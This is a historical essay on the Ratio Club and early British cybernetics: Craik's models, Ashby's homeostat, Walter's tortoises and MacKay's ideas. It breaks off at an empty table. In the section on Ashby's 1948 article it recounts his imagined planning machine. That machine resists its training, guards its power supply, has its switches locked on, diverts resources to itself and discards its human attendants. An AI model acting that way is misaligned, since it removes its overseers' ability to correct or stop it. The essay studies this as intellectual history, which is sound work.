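# The Ratio Club and British cybernetics: early ideas of machines that exceed their designers, 1946 to 1965

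## Before the club: wartime science and the idea of a thinking machine

The Ratio Club was a London dining club of about twenty scientists, most of them young, who met from 1949 to 1955, with a reunion in 1958, to talk about brains and machines. Its members included the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, the mathematician Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. Between 1946 and 1965, several of them argued in lectures, broadcasts, articles and books that a machine could outperform the people who built it, and a few asked what would happen then. People now dispute who first made that argument, in what setting and to what audience. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and some critics attribute worry about superintelligent machines to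 the same, largely Californian, milieu. British scientists published versions of that worry before the milieu existed, so the dispute depends partly on who those scientists were and whether anyone later read them.

"Exceeding the designer" can mean three things. A machine can behave in a way its designer did not foresee, as when a robot vacuum cleaner pushes the bathroom door shut and traps itself inside. It can perform a task better than its designer, as a pocket calculator does with long division. It can also escape its designer's control, as a computer virus does when it keeps spreading after its author wants it stopped. An argument that a machine does one of these things does not show that it does the others. The calculator is predictable and anyone can stop it by removing the battery, while the virus may be doing exactly what its author planned, with no skill that the author lacks.

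Fear of losing control to machines is much older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer, applied Darwin's new theory to machinery in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand. He wrote that people were making their own successors by daily giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day do for machines what intellect had done for mankind. He expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly because they would need people to feed, mend and reproduce them. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun. Butler argued from analogy and the pace of past improvement, and had no theory of how a machine might regulate itself. He reworked the idea in three chapters of his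 novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in the preface to its second edition he denied that he had meant to make fun of Darwin. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on the Victorian background, quotes Disraeli marvelling at "machines making machines" in 1844. It also describes a talk of about 1867 in which the economist Alfred Marshall outlined a learning machine to a Cambridge discussion society, and an 1879 essay in which George Eliot imagined unconscious machines replacing humanity.

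### Cybernetics, feedback and the bit

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, emerged in the 1940s. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it after the Greek word for steersman in his book *Cybernetics* (1948). Wiener and his colleagues held that the same kinds of mechanism keep an animal alive, a ship on course and a gun on target, and that the same mathematics describes them all.

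The central mechanism is negative feedback, which means using the error in a system's output to correct that output. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. James Watt's governor reduces the steam when an engine runs too fast and increases it when the engine slows. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes this as a circle of causes in which an action has an effect, the mechanism compares the effect with a goal, and the difference sets the next action.

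Engineers needed a theory of this because a corrective mechanism can destabilize the system it was meant to steady. Suppose a gun points 8 degrees away from its target, and each correction subtracts *k* times the remaining error. After *n* corrections the error is 8 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ degrees. If *k* is one half, the error falls from 8 degrees to 4, 2, 1 and on towards zero. If *k* is 1.5, the gun overshoots each time, but by less and less, and still settles. If *k* is above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The same mathematics might describe a hand that shakes as it reaches for a glass.

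The other idea was a measure of information. In 1948 Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, defined information by the uncertainty a message removes, given all the messages that might have come instead. The unit is the bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. One yes-or-no answer can settle which of two cards someone is holding, and three can settle which of eight. Choosing one of *N* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *N* bits. The Enigma machine, which German forces used to encipher their messages, had three wheels with 26 positions each, giving 26³, or 17,576, combinations. Picking out the right one takes a little over 14 bits.

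Because Shannon's measure of information does not depend on what a message means, it could express the capacity of a telephone line, an optic nerve and a cipher machine in the same unit. It also made it possible to ask how much information a designer puts into a machine and how much comes out, and to answer in numbers.

### Radar, guns and codes

British scientists had come upon much of this before Wiener's book appeared. Britain did very little biological research for the war effort, and the authorities gave most biologists some training in electronics and drafted them into work on radar and communications. *The Ratio Club* (2008), a history by Husbands and Holland based on archives and interviews with surviving members, describes how this work affected them. A radar receiver picks up a faint echo mixed with random electrical noise, and its designer has to find the best way to recover the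 echo. Biologists who had worked on that problem saw the receiver as a kind of artificial sense organ and thought the mathematics might apply to an eye or an ear.

The people concerned had substantial roles in the work. John Pringle, a Cambridge zoologist, had made the first recordings from single nerve cells in insects before the war. At barely thirty, he was for a time in charge of all airborne radar development in Britain. Thomas Gold had studied engineering and been held in an internment camp before he worked on radar. After the war he moved to the Cambridge zoology department, where he proposed that the inner ear works by feedback.

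An anti-aircraft gun has to point to where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives, so somebody or something must predict the aircraft's path. In the United States, Wiener worked on such a predictor with the engineer Julian Bigelow. Asaro notes that it never performed very well, but the work led the two men and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to conclude that purposive behaviour, in a gun or an animal, depends on continual self-correction. In Britain, the neurologist John Bates and the psychologist William Hick, both later members of the club, studied how people track a moving target by eye, and Bates built tank-gun simulators to measure how well they did it. A gunner sees a gap between his sight and the target, turns a handle to close it, and sees a new gap. He is part of a feedback loop, so an engineer who wants the loop to settle has to know the gunner's delays and overshoots as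 well as the motor's.

Engineers, in turn, moved into the study of the brain. Donald MacKay, a physicist, spent the war working on the theory of automatic computing and on artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors. When newspapers began calling the first digital computers "electronic brains", he felt sure that the brain was not a digital computer. He also did not think it was an analogue computer in the usual sense, a machine that represents quantities by something continuously variable, such as a voltage. MacKay recalled in lectures of 1986 that wondering what the brain was instead started his "slippery slope into brain research".

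Bates wrote in 1952 that Wiener's ideas had been common knowledge among biologists who met engineers during the war, and that these people would not acknowledge any particular debt to him. Bates had an interest in saying so, and some of the club's more mathematical members had probably used Wiener's methods from wartime technical reports. But the dates support much of his claim of independence, since Ashby published a feedback account of adaptive behaviour in 1940, three years before Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published theirs. After three weeks in England in 1947, Wiener reported that interest in the subject was about as great and as well informed there as in the United States, though he thought the Americans had done more to bring the ideas together.

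Codebreaking came closest to the idea of a machine that thinks. At Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, Turing designed the Bombe in late 1939 to find the wheel positions a German operator had used to encipher an Enigma message. The codebreakers began with a "crib", a phrase they expected the message to contain, such as the German for "weather for the night". The Bombe then ran through the wheel positions far faster than any clerk could, ruling out those inconsistent with the crib. People tested the few remaining candidates by hand on a replica Enigma to see whether German came out. Colossus, an electronic machine used from early 1944 against the more advanced Lorenz cipher, went further. Muggleton's *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence* notes that it used probability to decide which settings to try first.

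Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, call the Bombe the first milestone in the history of machine intelligence. That is generous, because the Bombe did only one job and could not learn. It outperformed its designer in the way a calculator does. But Turing seems to have drawn a broader lesson from it. By 1941 at the latest he was considering machines that would solve problems by a guided search through possible solutions, and in 1948 he wrote that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search". If that is right, the difference between finding an Enigma setting and finding a good chess move is the size of the search and how well it is guided.

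Off duty, Turing discussed chess-playing machines with Good, the main statistician in his section, and later with Donald Michie, another young codebreaker. By the end of the war they were discussing machines that could learn. Turing also circulated a typescript on machine intelligence among colleagues, which Copeland and Proudfoot consider the earliest paper in the field. No copy survives, so it is unknown whether he already expected machines to outdo people. Its few readers were bound by the Official Secrets Act, and hardly anyone outside knew that Colossus had existed until the 1970s. Turing and Good had watched electronic machines do skilled mental work at great speed, but after the war they could not tell their new colleagues about it.

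### Kenneth Craik's small-scale models

*The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943), the book that later members of the club most admired, was published openly during the war. Kenneth Craik was a Scottish psychologist who had studied philosophy at Edinburgh before moving to Cambridge in 1936, and he worked during the war on the design of equipment that people could operate efficiently. He started from the observation that thought can predict events. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will bear a train without building it first. Craik divided this process into three steps: the engineer translates the outside situation into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into the world, by building the bridge or by recognising that a prediction has come true.

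Machines already modelled physical processes. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add together oscillations of different frequencies, and their sum rose and fell as the tide would at a given port. The predictor worked because the relations among its parts matched the relations among the things they stood for, even though it looked nothing like the sea. Craik defined a model in these terms, as any physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. A model can be cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing, which is why shipbuilders tested the design of the liner Queen Mary with a model in a tank.

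Craik hypothesised that the brain is a modelling device of this kind. The sense organs translate outside events into patterns of nervous activity, the patterns interact, and the outcome drives the muscles. An animal that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Craik also offered an explanation of why brains are so much more versatile than tide predictors. Someone who tries to find out how far the whole numbers go by piling up bricks will fail because the pile falls over or the bricks run out, neither of which has anything to do with number. A nervous system only has to produce combinations of active elements, and these need not be stable as physical objects.

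Craik offered this as a hypothesis, to be followed until it broke down, and admitted that the evidence from anatomy and electrical recording was scanty. In 1944 Ashby, then a psychiatrist with no reputation in the field, wrote to him that the weak point was the word "model", since almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect. Ashby proposed the mathematical term isomorphism, which means a matching of the elements of two systems that preserves the relations among them. Craik took the point seriously enough to send a three-page reply. Craik had also suggested that a brain of randomly connected nerve cells might become orderly through experience. Ashby told him that he had already established that this was so, provided "orderly" meant behaving in a way that preserves the organism.

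Craik denied that only minds could predict, and he remarked in passing that the differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine of the 1930s, solved problems that no other method could tackle. Anyone who accepted both points had no reason in principle to suppose that a machine's predictions must always be worse than its maker's. Craik himself did not argue that machines would surpass people, and he thought the flexibility of human prediction hard to imitate.

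Craik was killed in a traffic accident while cycling in Cambridge on the last day of the war in Europe. He was 31, and had recently become the first director of the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit. Much of his work existed only as notes and official papers. Bates and Hick tried to put one set of notes in order, and it appeared in 1948 as "Theory of the Human Operator in Control Systems". In September 1949 the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, a founder of cybernetics, told a London medical audience that apart from one little book Craik's work was buried in government reports, and urged them to get it published. Husbands and Holland (2012), in *Warren McCulloch and the British Cyberneticians*, trace the 1966 volume of Craik's papers to that appeal.

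The British group therefore began without the person best placed to lead it. In his notes for the club's first meeting, Bates wrote "No Craik" under membership and underlined it three times. Somebody at the meeting proposed calling the group the Craik Club. Grey Walter had met Wiener's circle in America in 1946, and in a 1947 letter he told the Cambridge physiologist Lord Adrian that the Americans were thinking along the same lines as Craik but "with much less sparkle and humour". Walter had talked with Craik during the war, and he later said those conversations first inspired the small wheeled robots that made him famous.

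## 1946 to 1951: Ashby's homeostat and Grey Walter's tortoises

Ashby had told Craik in 1944 that a brain with random connections could become orderly through experience. By March 1948 he had a machine, which he named the homeostat, to demonstrate the principle. He was a hospital psychiatrist and pathologist who pursued the theory of the brain as a hobby. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes the private notebooks he kept on the subject from 1928 until he died in 1972, which run to 25 volumes and 7,189 pages.

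### The kitten and the fire

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) introduces his problem using the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. The kitten may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or dab at them with a paw. Later it sits where the fire warms it without burning it. Nobody designed that behaviour, and the kitten's genes did not specify it in detail. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could change its own behaviour, and why the changes would usually be for the better.

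Negative feedback could not be the whole answer, because something has to make the feedback negative. An engineer wires a radar-controlled gun so that an error moves the shells towards the aircraft. If one connection were reversed, the gun would steer its shells away. Natural selection set the connections in insects by eliminating those with the wrong ones. But a cat has to learn to go towards red meat and away from red embers. Ashby concluded in a 1948 article, later reprinted in Radio Electronics (1949), that a mammal's brain "has to work out an essential part of its own wiring".

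Ashby's solution was ultrastability, which uses two feedback loops. The first links the animal to its surroundings and runs all the time. The kitten moves, its skin gets hotter or cooler, and it moves again. The second loop depends on the essential variables, the quantities such as body temperature that must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. While they stay within those limits, the second loop does nothing. When one of them goes outside, the second loop changes the settings of the first at random until it finds settings that bring the variable back. Those settings then stay in place because nothing disturbs them. Ashby compared this to natural selection, since unstable arrangements destroy themselves and stable ones remain.

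He used an automatic pilot to illustrate how ultrastability differs from ordinary feedback. If a mechanic connected an ordinary autopilot the wrong way round to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft, it would respond to a small roll to the right by rolling the aircraft further and further right. An ultrastable autopilot would start the same way, but the growing roll would trigger new settings until one of them levelled the wings. A mechanic could connect such an autopilot at random, provided the aircraft had enough height to survive the first few trials.

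### Turing's advice

Ashby recorded his first design in November 1946. He called it an "Isomorphism making machine", using the term he had recommended to Craik, according to ashby.info's *Biography*, which his daughter Jill wrote from his notebooks and her own memories. That month Turing, who was designing a computer called the ACE at the National Physical Laboratory, wrote to Ashby for the first time. In the letter, which ashby.info reproduces, Turing advised him to "do your experiments on the ACE, instead of building a special machine".

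Turing's reason was that a general-purpose computer can imitate other machines. A brain may work by growing new connections between its cells. A computer can model this without any change to its own wiring, because a program can keep a list of which cells connect to which and alter the list. Turing added that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing.

The ACE existed only as a design, and Ashby went ahead with his special machine. Some time after it was working, he wrote to Turing again. According to the Archives Hub catalogue's summary of this second letter, Ashby compared the homeostat with the ACE and said he thought the ACE could imitate it. This concession bears on his public claims about the difference between the two kinds of machine.

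### How the homeostat worked

Ashby and his laboratory assistant, Denis Bannister, built the homeostat in their spare time at Barnwood House, a private mental hospital in Gloucester. They used four control units from Royal Air Force bombing equipment. After some wiring mistakes and a burn-out, it worked on the evening of 16 March 1948, and on 1 May Ashby demonstrated it to a society of brain-wave researchers at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol.

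The machine consisted of four identical boxes. Each had a magnet on top that could swing from side to side, with a wire attached that dipped into a small trough of water. Electrodes at the ends of the trough made the voltage vary along it, so the wire picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's position. A valve turned this voltage into an output current, which was zero when the magnet was central and grew as the magnet moved away. The current's direction depended on which side the magnet was on.

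Each box sent its current to the other three, where it passed through coils that pushed their magnets. A fourth coil in each box could feed the box's own output back to it. Once Ashby switched the machine on, the magnets all pushed one another, forming the first feedback loop. Its behaviour depended on two settings for each connection, one for the direction of the incoming current and one for its strength. With some combinations of settings, the four magnets moved to the centre and resisted displacement, while with others each movement made the next one larger until the magnets swung to the ends of their troughs.

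The second loop used a uniselector, a rotary switch of the kind found in telephone exchanges, with 25 positions. Ashby wired the positions to give different directions and strengths of connection, taking the values from a published table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its box's current became strong enough to close a relay, and the uniselector moved to its next position. A timer allowed one step every two or three seconds, so each new setting had time to take effect. When the magnet came back, the relay opened and the uniselector stayed where it was. The magnet's angle thus served as an essential variable. Four uniselectors with 25 positions each gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, so it takes a little under 19 bits to specify one.

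Ashby recorded one run with two boxes. He controlled the effect of box 1 on box 2 by hand and left the effect of box 2 on box 1 to a uniselector. At first, when magnet 2 moved up, magnet 1 followed, and box 1 then pushed magnet 2 back down. The pair was stable, so when Ashby displaced a magnet, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection from box 1 to box 2. Now when magnet 2 moved up, magnet 1 still followed, but box 1 pushed magnet 2 further up, and both magnets kept moving away from the centre. The relay in box 1 closed and the uniselector took one step, to a setting that happened to reverse the connection from box 2 to box 1. With both connections reversed, the pair was stable again. When Ashby repeated the reversal, the uniselector needed three steps to restore stability.

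Ashby's colleagues tried to disrupt the homeostat. They reversed a magnet, reversed the voltage on a trough, and put bars across the troughs so that the magnets could swing to one side only. They also joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, which forced the pair to move together. Each time, the machine settled on a new stable combination. The settings it reached with the fibre in place depended on the fibre, and the machine became unstable when Ashby gently lifted it away.

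Ashby stressed that nobody had thought of these complications until after the machine was built, so he could not have planned the responses to them. The homeostat therefore exceeded its designer in the sense that he did not foresee which settings it would end up with, although he had predicted that it would reach some stable state. He wrote that an onlooker might find the adjustment surprising, while those who knew the principle could see it was "inevitable". The homeostat did not perform better than he could, since anyone who understood the two-box run could have restored stability at once by turning one switch.

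### The article of December 1948

Between 1940 and 1947 Ashby published about ten papers on equilibrium and adaptation. Asaro (1999), in *Bibliography*, lists them under journals such as Mind and Psychometrika. Ashby published his paper on the homeostat, "Design for a Brain", in the trade magazine Electronic Engineering in December 1948, more than three years before the book of the same name.

Most of the article describes the machine, which Ashby thought "too larval" to count as a brain. He nevertheless wrote that making a synthetic brain now required little more than time and labour. His proposed test for one was to ask how much of its performance, however dazzling, the designer had enforced in detail and how much the machine had contributed.

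Ashby applied the test to chess. A computer like the ACE cannot usually analyse a game to the end, so it needs a criterion for judging positions. If the designer supplies it, Ashby argued, the computer's strategy can be as good as the designer's but no better, and its thousandth game will be no better than its first. He called such a machine a "slave-brain". A perfected homeostat would receive only signals that it had made an illegal move or that the game had ended in mate. Its early games would be very bad, but it would gradually drop losing lines of play, and in time its games could show a "depth of strategy beyond that of the man who designed it". Ashby said this prospect was "now in view" and defended the claim at greater length in 1952.

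Ashby drew too sharp a contrast between the two machines. If the ACE could imitate a homeostat, as he told Turing, it could also imitate a homeostat that improved at chess. A machine that alters its own procedure in response to its results can get better with practice, whether it is a digital computer or a device built from magnets and water. Ashby had found a real difference between fixed and self-adjusting procedures, but he had attributed it to the hardware.

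The article then turned from chess to the world's political and economic problems, which Ashby wrote sometimes seemed too complex even for experts. He suggested that in the distant future people might feed a machine tables of statistics and volumes of scientific facts. After a time, it might produce a vast set of instructions, "rather meaningless to those who had to obey them", which would nevertheless gradually resolve the problems by using laws of nature that people did not yet understand.

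He named two disadvantages, the first of which was "temperament". A designer has to fix many details arbitrarily, such as the voltage on the valves, without knowing how they will affect the machine's behaviour as a whole. One machine might try to solve every problem by immediate violent action, and another might keep collecting information and do nothing as long as any doubt remained. The designer would build in some temperament without intending to, and it would appear in a form too complex for the designer to understand.

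The second and more serious danger was "selfishness". The machine would judge an action by the feedback it received, not by whether the action benefited people. Its makers would no doubt train it heavily to act for their benefit. But Ashby thought that if it really developed its own powers, it was "bound eventually to recover from this".

Ashby imagined the machine's plans beginning to pay more attention to its own welfare, including its power supply and the price of valves. By this time the world depends on it for economic planning, so people accept its suggestion that they bury it deep underground for safety, and they agree to lock its power switches permanently in the "on" position. The machine plans the national budget, and more and more of the money goes into its own development. It issues so many directives that people hardly notice that the valve factories are to deliver straight into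 its repair equipment, or that it will draw power from its own atomic piles. They may not realise that it has already decided it no longer needs its human attendants. Ashby then asked how this would turn out, and suggested that the simplest way to find out was to "make the thing and see".

This prediction of escape from control was in print by the end of 1948. It resembles Butler's letter of 1863, in which people also become servants by small and reasonable steps. But Ashby could argue from a mechanism, the homeostat, which responds only to the variable that closes its relay. If its builders want it to serve another purpose, they have to make sure that the variable tracks that purpose.

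The weak step in the argument is the claim that the machine would recover from its training. The homeostat gives no evidence for this, because its builder chose the essential variable and the machine could not change it. The homeostat also did not respond to the state of its own power supply. A better argument would be that almost any variable is easier to keep within limits if the power stays on, so a capable machine would come to protect its power supply whatever its builders had asked it to do. Ashby came close to this argument when he wrote that a "sensible machine" could not ignore such things, but he did not develop it.

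Ashby's later theory also gives a reason to doubt his closing advice. In his 1952 book he admitted that an ultrastable system usually fails when its surroundings contain sudden and lethal changes, because it learns that a setting is bad only by trying it. He mentioned the pike that swims into a sheet of glass, and the need to make the first dose of rat poison fatal. Building the planning machine to see what happens would be the same kind of trial.

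Pickering (2010), in *Sketches of Another Future*, points out that Ashby considered two ways of connecting homeostats. In the first, all the units are free to adjust to one another. In the second, some have fixed settings, so the rest have to do all the adjusting. Ashby understood psychiatric treatment in the second way, with the doctor as the fixed unit and the patient as the one who changes. Pickering says that Ashby thought of social planning in the first way, with planners and the people they plan for adapting to each other. The 1948 scenario also starts in the first way, but when people lock the switches they fix one of their own settings, and after that they do the adapting.

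### Who heard about it

The warning circulated among people who repaired and built radios. In March 1949, the American magazine Radio Electronics reprinted the whole article by arrangement with its London publisher. The passage imagining the machine's takeover of the valve factories appeared on the same page as advice on improving the sound of television sets. In June, Radio Science (1949), a Sydney monthly, ran the article between one on Geiger counters and instructions for a portable receiver. Its editors billed the article as "highly controversial", and in their summary they changed "the man who designed it" to "its master".

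The press also covered the homeostat. According to ashby.info, the Herald gave it more prominence on its front page than the naming of the four-week-old Prince Charles. In January 1949 Time, under the title "The Thinking Machine", described it as "the closest thing to a synthetic brain so far designed by man". The BBC also made a radio broadcast on "The Mechanical Brain". Time's phrase compared the machine to a brain without suggesting that it was dangerous, and the comparison did not go much further than Ashby, who had said the homeostat was hardly a brain but could easily be extended.

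Ashby encouraged this publicity and pasted the cuttings into his notebooks, although he wrote in a private note, which Haug quotes, that he feared becoming "conspicuous". Scientists were divided. Wiener called ultrastability "one of the great philosophical contributions of the present day". But when Ashby presented the homeostat in New York in March 1952, at one of the Macy conferences where American cyberneticists met, the audience was sceptical. According to Ezequiel Di Paolo and Inman Harvey, quoted on ashby.info, the listeners found it implausible that random changes alone could produce learning.

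### Memory, search time and DAMS

The doubters had a good case, and Ashby raised many of their objections himself. The homeostat does not learn from its past. If it adapts to one environment and then to a second, it loses the first adaptation, and when the first environment returns, it takes as long to adapt as before. Ashby contrasted this with a child, who can learn what two times three is without forgetting two times two. The homeostat also shows no gradual improvement. In one record it failed three times and then succeeded completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day.

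In the 1948 article Ashby called the loss of old adaptations a minor difficulty that more units and some small alterations would overcome. By 1952 he had calculated that going through all 390,625 combinations at two or three seconds each would take between nine and fourteen days. The four-unit machine did not need to do this, because many combinations were stable and it stopped at the first one it reached. In the runs with one or two boxes it took between one and four steps, but harder problems would require longer searches.

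Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of being stable in a given environment, and the machine takes one second on average to find a stable one. If a single setting has to suit two environments, the chance falls to one in a hundred. For *N* environments it is one in 10ᴺ, and the average search takes 10ᴺ⁻¹ seconds. Three environments would take 100 seconds, and twenty would take 10¹⁹ seconds, or about 320 billion years, which Ashby called equivalent to "never". Adding units would make the search harder still. A homeostat with a hundred units would have 25¹⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 1 followed by 140 zeros, and Ashby judged that a system that large, with every part connected to every other, had practically no chance of finding a stable one.

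Ashby's remedy was to loosen the connections between the parts. If twenty separate mechanisms each dealt with one environment, searched at the same time and kept whatever worked, then on the same assumptions all twenty would finish in under four seconds on average. Such a system also improves gradually and keeps old adaptations when it makes new ones. But wholly separate mechanisms cannot coordinate. A learner driver who steers towards the pavement when changing gear has too much connection between the two actions, while a driver whose steering took no account of the brakes would have too little. Ashby therefore wanted a system whose parts would connect and separate as the task required.

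Ashby tried to build one in DAMS, short for "dispersive and multistable system", a larger machine with much of its wiring left to chance. Pickering writes that Ashby's quest for a synthetic brain "foundered" with this project in the 1950s. The perfected homeostat that was to play deep chess and plan the economy was never built. The 1948 predictions that a machine would outperform its designer and escape his control depended on scaling up a method that Ashby showed in 1952 would not scale.

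### Grey Walter's tortoises

Ashby usually spent his Thursdays with Grey Walter and Frederick Golla, the director of the Burden Institute. Walter was an expert on recording the brain's electrical activity. According to the magazine Cosmonaut, he had designed radar scanning systems during the war. In 1948 and 1949 he built two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises because of their shells. Husbands and Holland describe them as the first autonomous mobile robots, and the first robots used explicitly to study ideas about how brains work.

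Walter wanted to find out how much behaviour he could get from very few parts with fixed connections, whereas Ashby had started with random ones. Each tortoise had two artificial nerve cells, made from two valves and two relays. It could sense light and touch. A photocell mounted on the steering column turned with the front wheel, so it swept round the room like a radar aerial. The shell hung loosely over the body and closed a switch when it touched something. One motor drove the front wheel and another steered it.

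In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel, and the tortoise wandered in loops. When the photocell pointed at a moderate light, the steering motor stopped, and the tortoise drove towards the light. Very bright light switched the steering on again, so the tortoise turned away before reaching the lamp. When the shell touched an obstacle, the circuit began to oscillate. The tortoise then alternately pushed and turned, without responding to light, until it was clear of the obstacle.

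The same circuit brought the tortoise back to its charger. Walter put a bright lamp in the charging hutch. When the battery was full, the amplifier was so sensitive that the lamp repelled the tortoise at close range. As the battery ran down, the amplifier became less sensitive, and the lamp attracted the tortoise even at close range. The tortoise drove into the hutch, where electrical contacts recharged it. The lamp then repelled it again, and it drove out.

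Walter had fitted a small lamp on the front of the tortoise to show when the steering motor was running. The lamp caused the behaviour that attracted most comment, which occurred in front of a mirror. When the photocell picked up the lamp's reflection, the steering motor stopped and the lamp went out. With no light to detect, the motor started again, the lamp came on, and the cycle repeated. Walter wrote that the tortoise flickered and jigged in front of the glass "like a clumsy Narcissus", and that a biologist who saw an animal do this might accept it as evidence of some self-awareness.

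Walter recorded the tortoises' paths in long-exposure photographs, with a candle fixed to the shell to leave a trail of light. The photographs are good evidence of where a tortoise went, as Ashby's pen tracings are of how far his magnets swung. Self-awareness is a poor interpretation of the path, because the circuit completely explains the flickering. A tortoise would respond the same way to any lamp that went out whenever the tortoise detected it. Walter's remark works better as a warning about what biologists infer from animal behaviour.

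Walter had not planned the mirror dance, which came from a lamp he had installed for another purpose. In that respect the tortoise exceeded its designer as the homeostat did, and more strikingly, since Walter had chosen every connection himself. But it did nothing better than he could. It looked after its own power supply, which Ashby had treated as a sign of a machine getting out of control, but Walter had designed it to do so and could pick it up and switch it off at any time.

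The tortoises were soon better known than the homeostat. *A Meeting that Missed its Mark*, a history of a 1951 Paris conference on calculating machines and human thought, says that the tortoises reached the mainstream press in 1950. Ashby, Walter, McCulloch and Wiener all attended the conference and were photographed together.

### MacKay on mindlike behaviour

Donald MacKay was a physicist whose wartime work on gun-directors had led him to study the brain. In "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", published in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science in 1951, he agreed that feedback was enough for a machine to pursue a goal, but he was more interested in whether a machine could form concepts that its designer had not given it.

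MacKay suggested that a machine might recognise a pattern by imitating it. A pointer that follows the outline of a triangle, for example, has to make three straight movements with a turn after each, and the machine could use this routine as its symbol for a triangle. The machine would try out routines partly at random, and each time one matched the input, the machine would become more likely to use it again. This addresses the homeostat's main fault, which is that a uniselector is no more likely to return to a good position after finding it once.

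A machine of this kind could come to classify the world in ways its designer had not thought of. MacKay had only a design in principle, so his paper made unforeseen behaviour more plausible but did not show that it would be superior. He also denied that behaviour could settle whether a machine had a mind. MacKay was a committed Christian, and he held that a complete mechanical account of what someone does can be true alongside an account in terms of thoughts and choices. In his view, building a machine that behaved like a person would not prove that people are merely machines. Ashby's planning machine could have taken over the valve factories whether or not it was conscious.

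## 1949 to 1958: the Ratio Club, its members, meetings and money

Before 1949, British scientists working on brains and machines argued mostly in pairs and by letter. In June 1947 the psychologist William Hick told Ashby that he was "not entirely happy" with the claim that random changes of setting would eventually produce stability. Ashby replied that he had no rigorous proof but little doubt that it was true in practice. Husbands and Holland, who quote the exchange, see it as a foretaste of the discussions Ratio Club members later had in person.

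### Founding the club

John Bates, of the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, had the idea for the club in July 1949, around the time of a Cambridge symposium on animal behaviour. On 27 July he wrote to Grey Walter to propose a dining club with a small, closed membership. Members would eat a simple meal, then turn their easy chairs towards a blackboard, where somebody would open a discussion without much preparation. They might meet once a quarter, at five shillings a head plus drinks. Bates suggested thirteen people, including himself, and said he knew about fifteen "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared".

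That phrase became the first rule of membership, though Bates applied it loosely. John Westcott, a young control engineer, had just spent a year in Wiener's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so he had learned at least some of the ideas from Wiener himself. Bates softened the wording when he invited Westcott. He wrote to Hick that Westcott and Donald MacKay had both worked in Wiener's laboratory during the war, but he was wrong about both men.

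The second rule excluded professors. British science was strongly hierarchical, and Bates did not want any member's rank to inhibit the others. A member who became a professor had to resign, at least in theory. Bates was less strict about age. Ashby, who had just turned 46, wrote in his journal that the group admitted only young people and that he did not know how he had got in. The club had no women, and Bates remarked in his notes for the first meeting that it also had no sociologists and no northerners.

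Choosing a name took several weeks. MacKay suggested naming the club after Babbage, Leibniz, Boole or Maxwell, or calling it the MR Club, for *machina ratiocinatrix* (Latin for "reasoning machine"), a phrase Wiener had used in *Cybernetics*. Bates preferred the Potter Club, after Humphrey Potter. According to legend, Potter was an eleven-year-old employed in 1713 to open and close a steam engine's valves, who tied cords to the engine's beam so that it worked them for him. After the first meeting Albert Uttley, who worked on radar and computing, proposed "Ratio", which he defined from a Latin dictionary as computation, or the faculty that calculates, plans and reasons. Half the surviving members later recalled pronouncing it as Latin, and half as the English word.

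The first meeting took place on 14 September 1949 in a basement room under the nurses' quarters at the National Hospital in Queen Square. Walter, the only founding member who missed it, sent apologies for "the delivery of a male homeostat", meaning the birth of his son. After sherry, Warren McCulloch spoke for an hour on "Finality and Form in Nervous Activity", a popular talk he had first given in 1946. Almost everyone was disappointed. Bates complained to Walter that McCulloch had "chunks of his purple stuff stored parrot-wise". Ashby wrote in his journal that the members did not have much to learn from McCulloch, "though he undoubtedly has brains". Husbands and Holland quote the entry in their article on McCulloch. McCulloch went on to Manchester to see Turing, who later called him a charlatan.

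Shortly before his talk to the club, McCulloch had given a much better one to London doctors at the Royal Society of Medicine. In the discussion, Frederick Golla of the Burden Institute objected that living beings could "objectify themselves" and that no machine ever could. McCulloch answered that he had already shown that machines can have ideas and purposes, and he thought it would not be hard to design one with reflective knowledge of its own thinking. That claim would have suited the club better than the talk he gave there. The members warmed to him in time, and they devoted the whole meeting of 2 July 1953 to his work.

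### The twenty-one members

At the first meeting, John Pringle proposed inviting a mathematician or two to "keep the biologists in order", and he and Thomas Gold suggested Turing. Turing replied that he was honoured but unlikely to come often because he was in Manchester, according to letters quoted in Wellcome Library's *Alan Turing and the Ratio Club* (2012). Philip Woodward, another mathematician, and William Rushton, a Cambridge physiologist, joined at about the same time. I. J. Good came as Bates's guest in December 1950, when Turing was speaking. Afterwards Good wrote to apologise for having been too vociferous and to ask whether he might join, and he became the twenty-first and last member.

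Twelve of the twenty-one members were doctors, biologists or psychologists who studied the brain, the nerves or behaviour. The other nine came from mathematics, physics, engineering or electronics, though several of them were already moving towards biology. Most members worked in Cambridge or London.

| Employer when the club began | Members |
|---|---|
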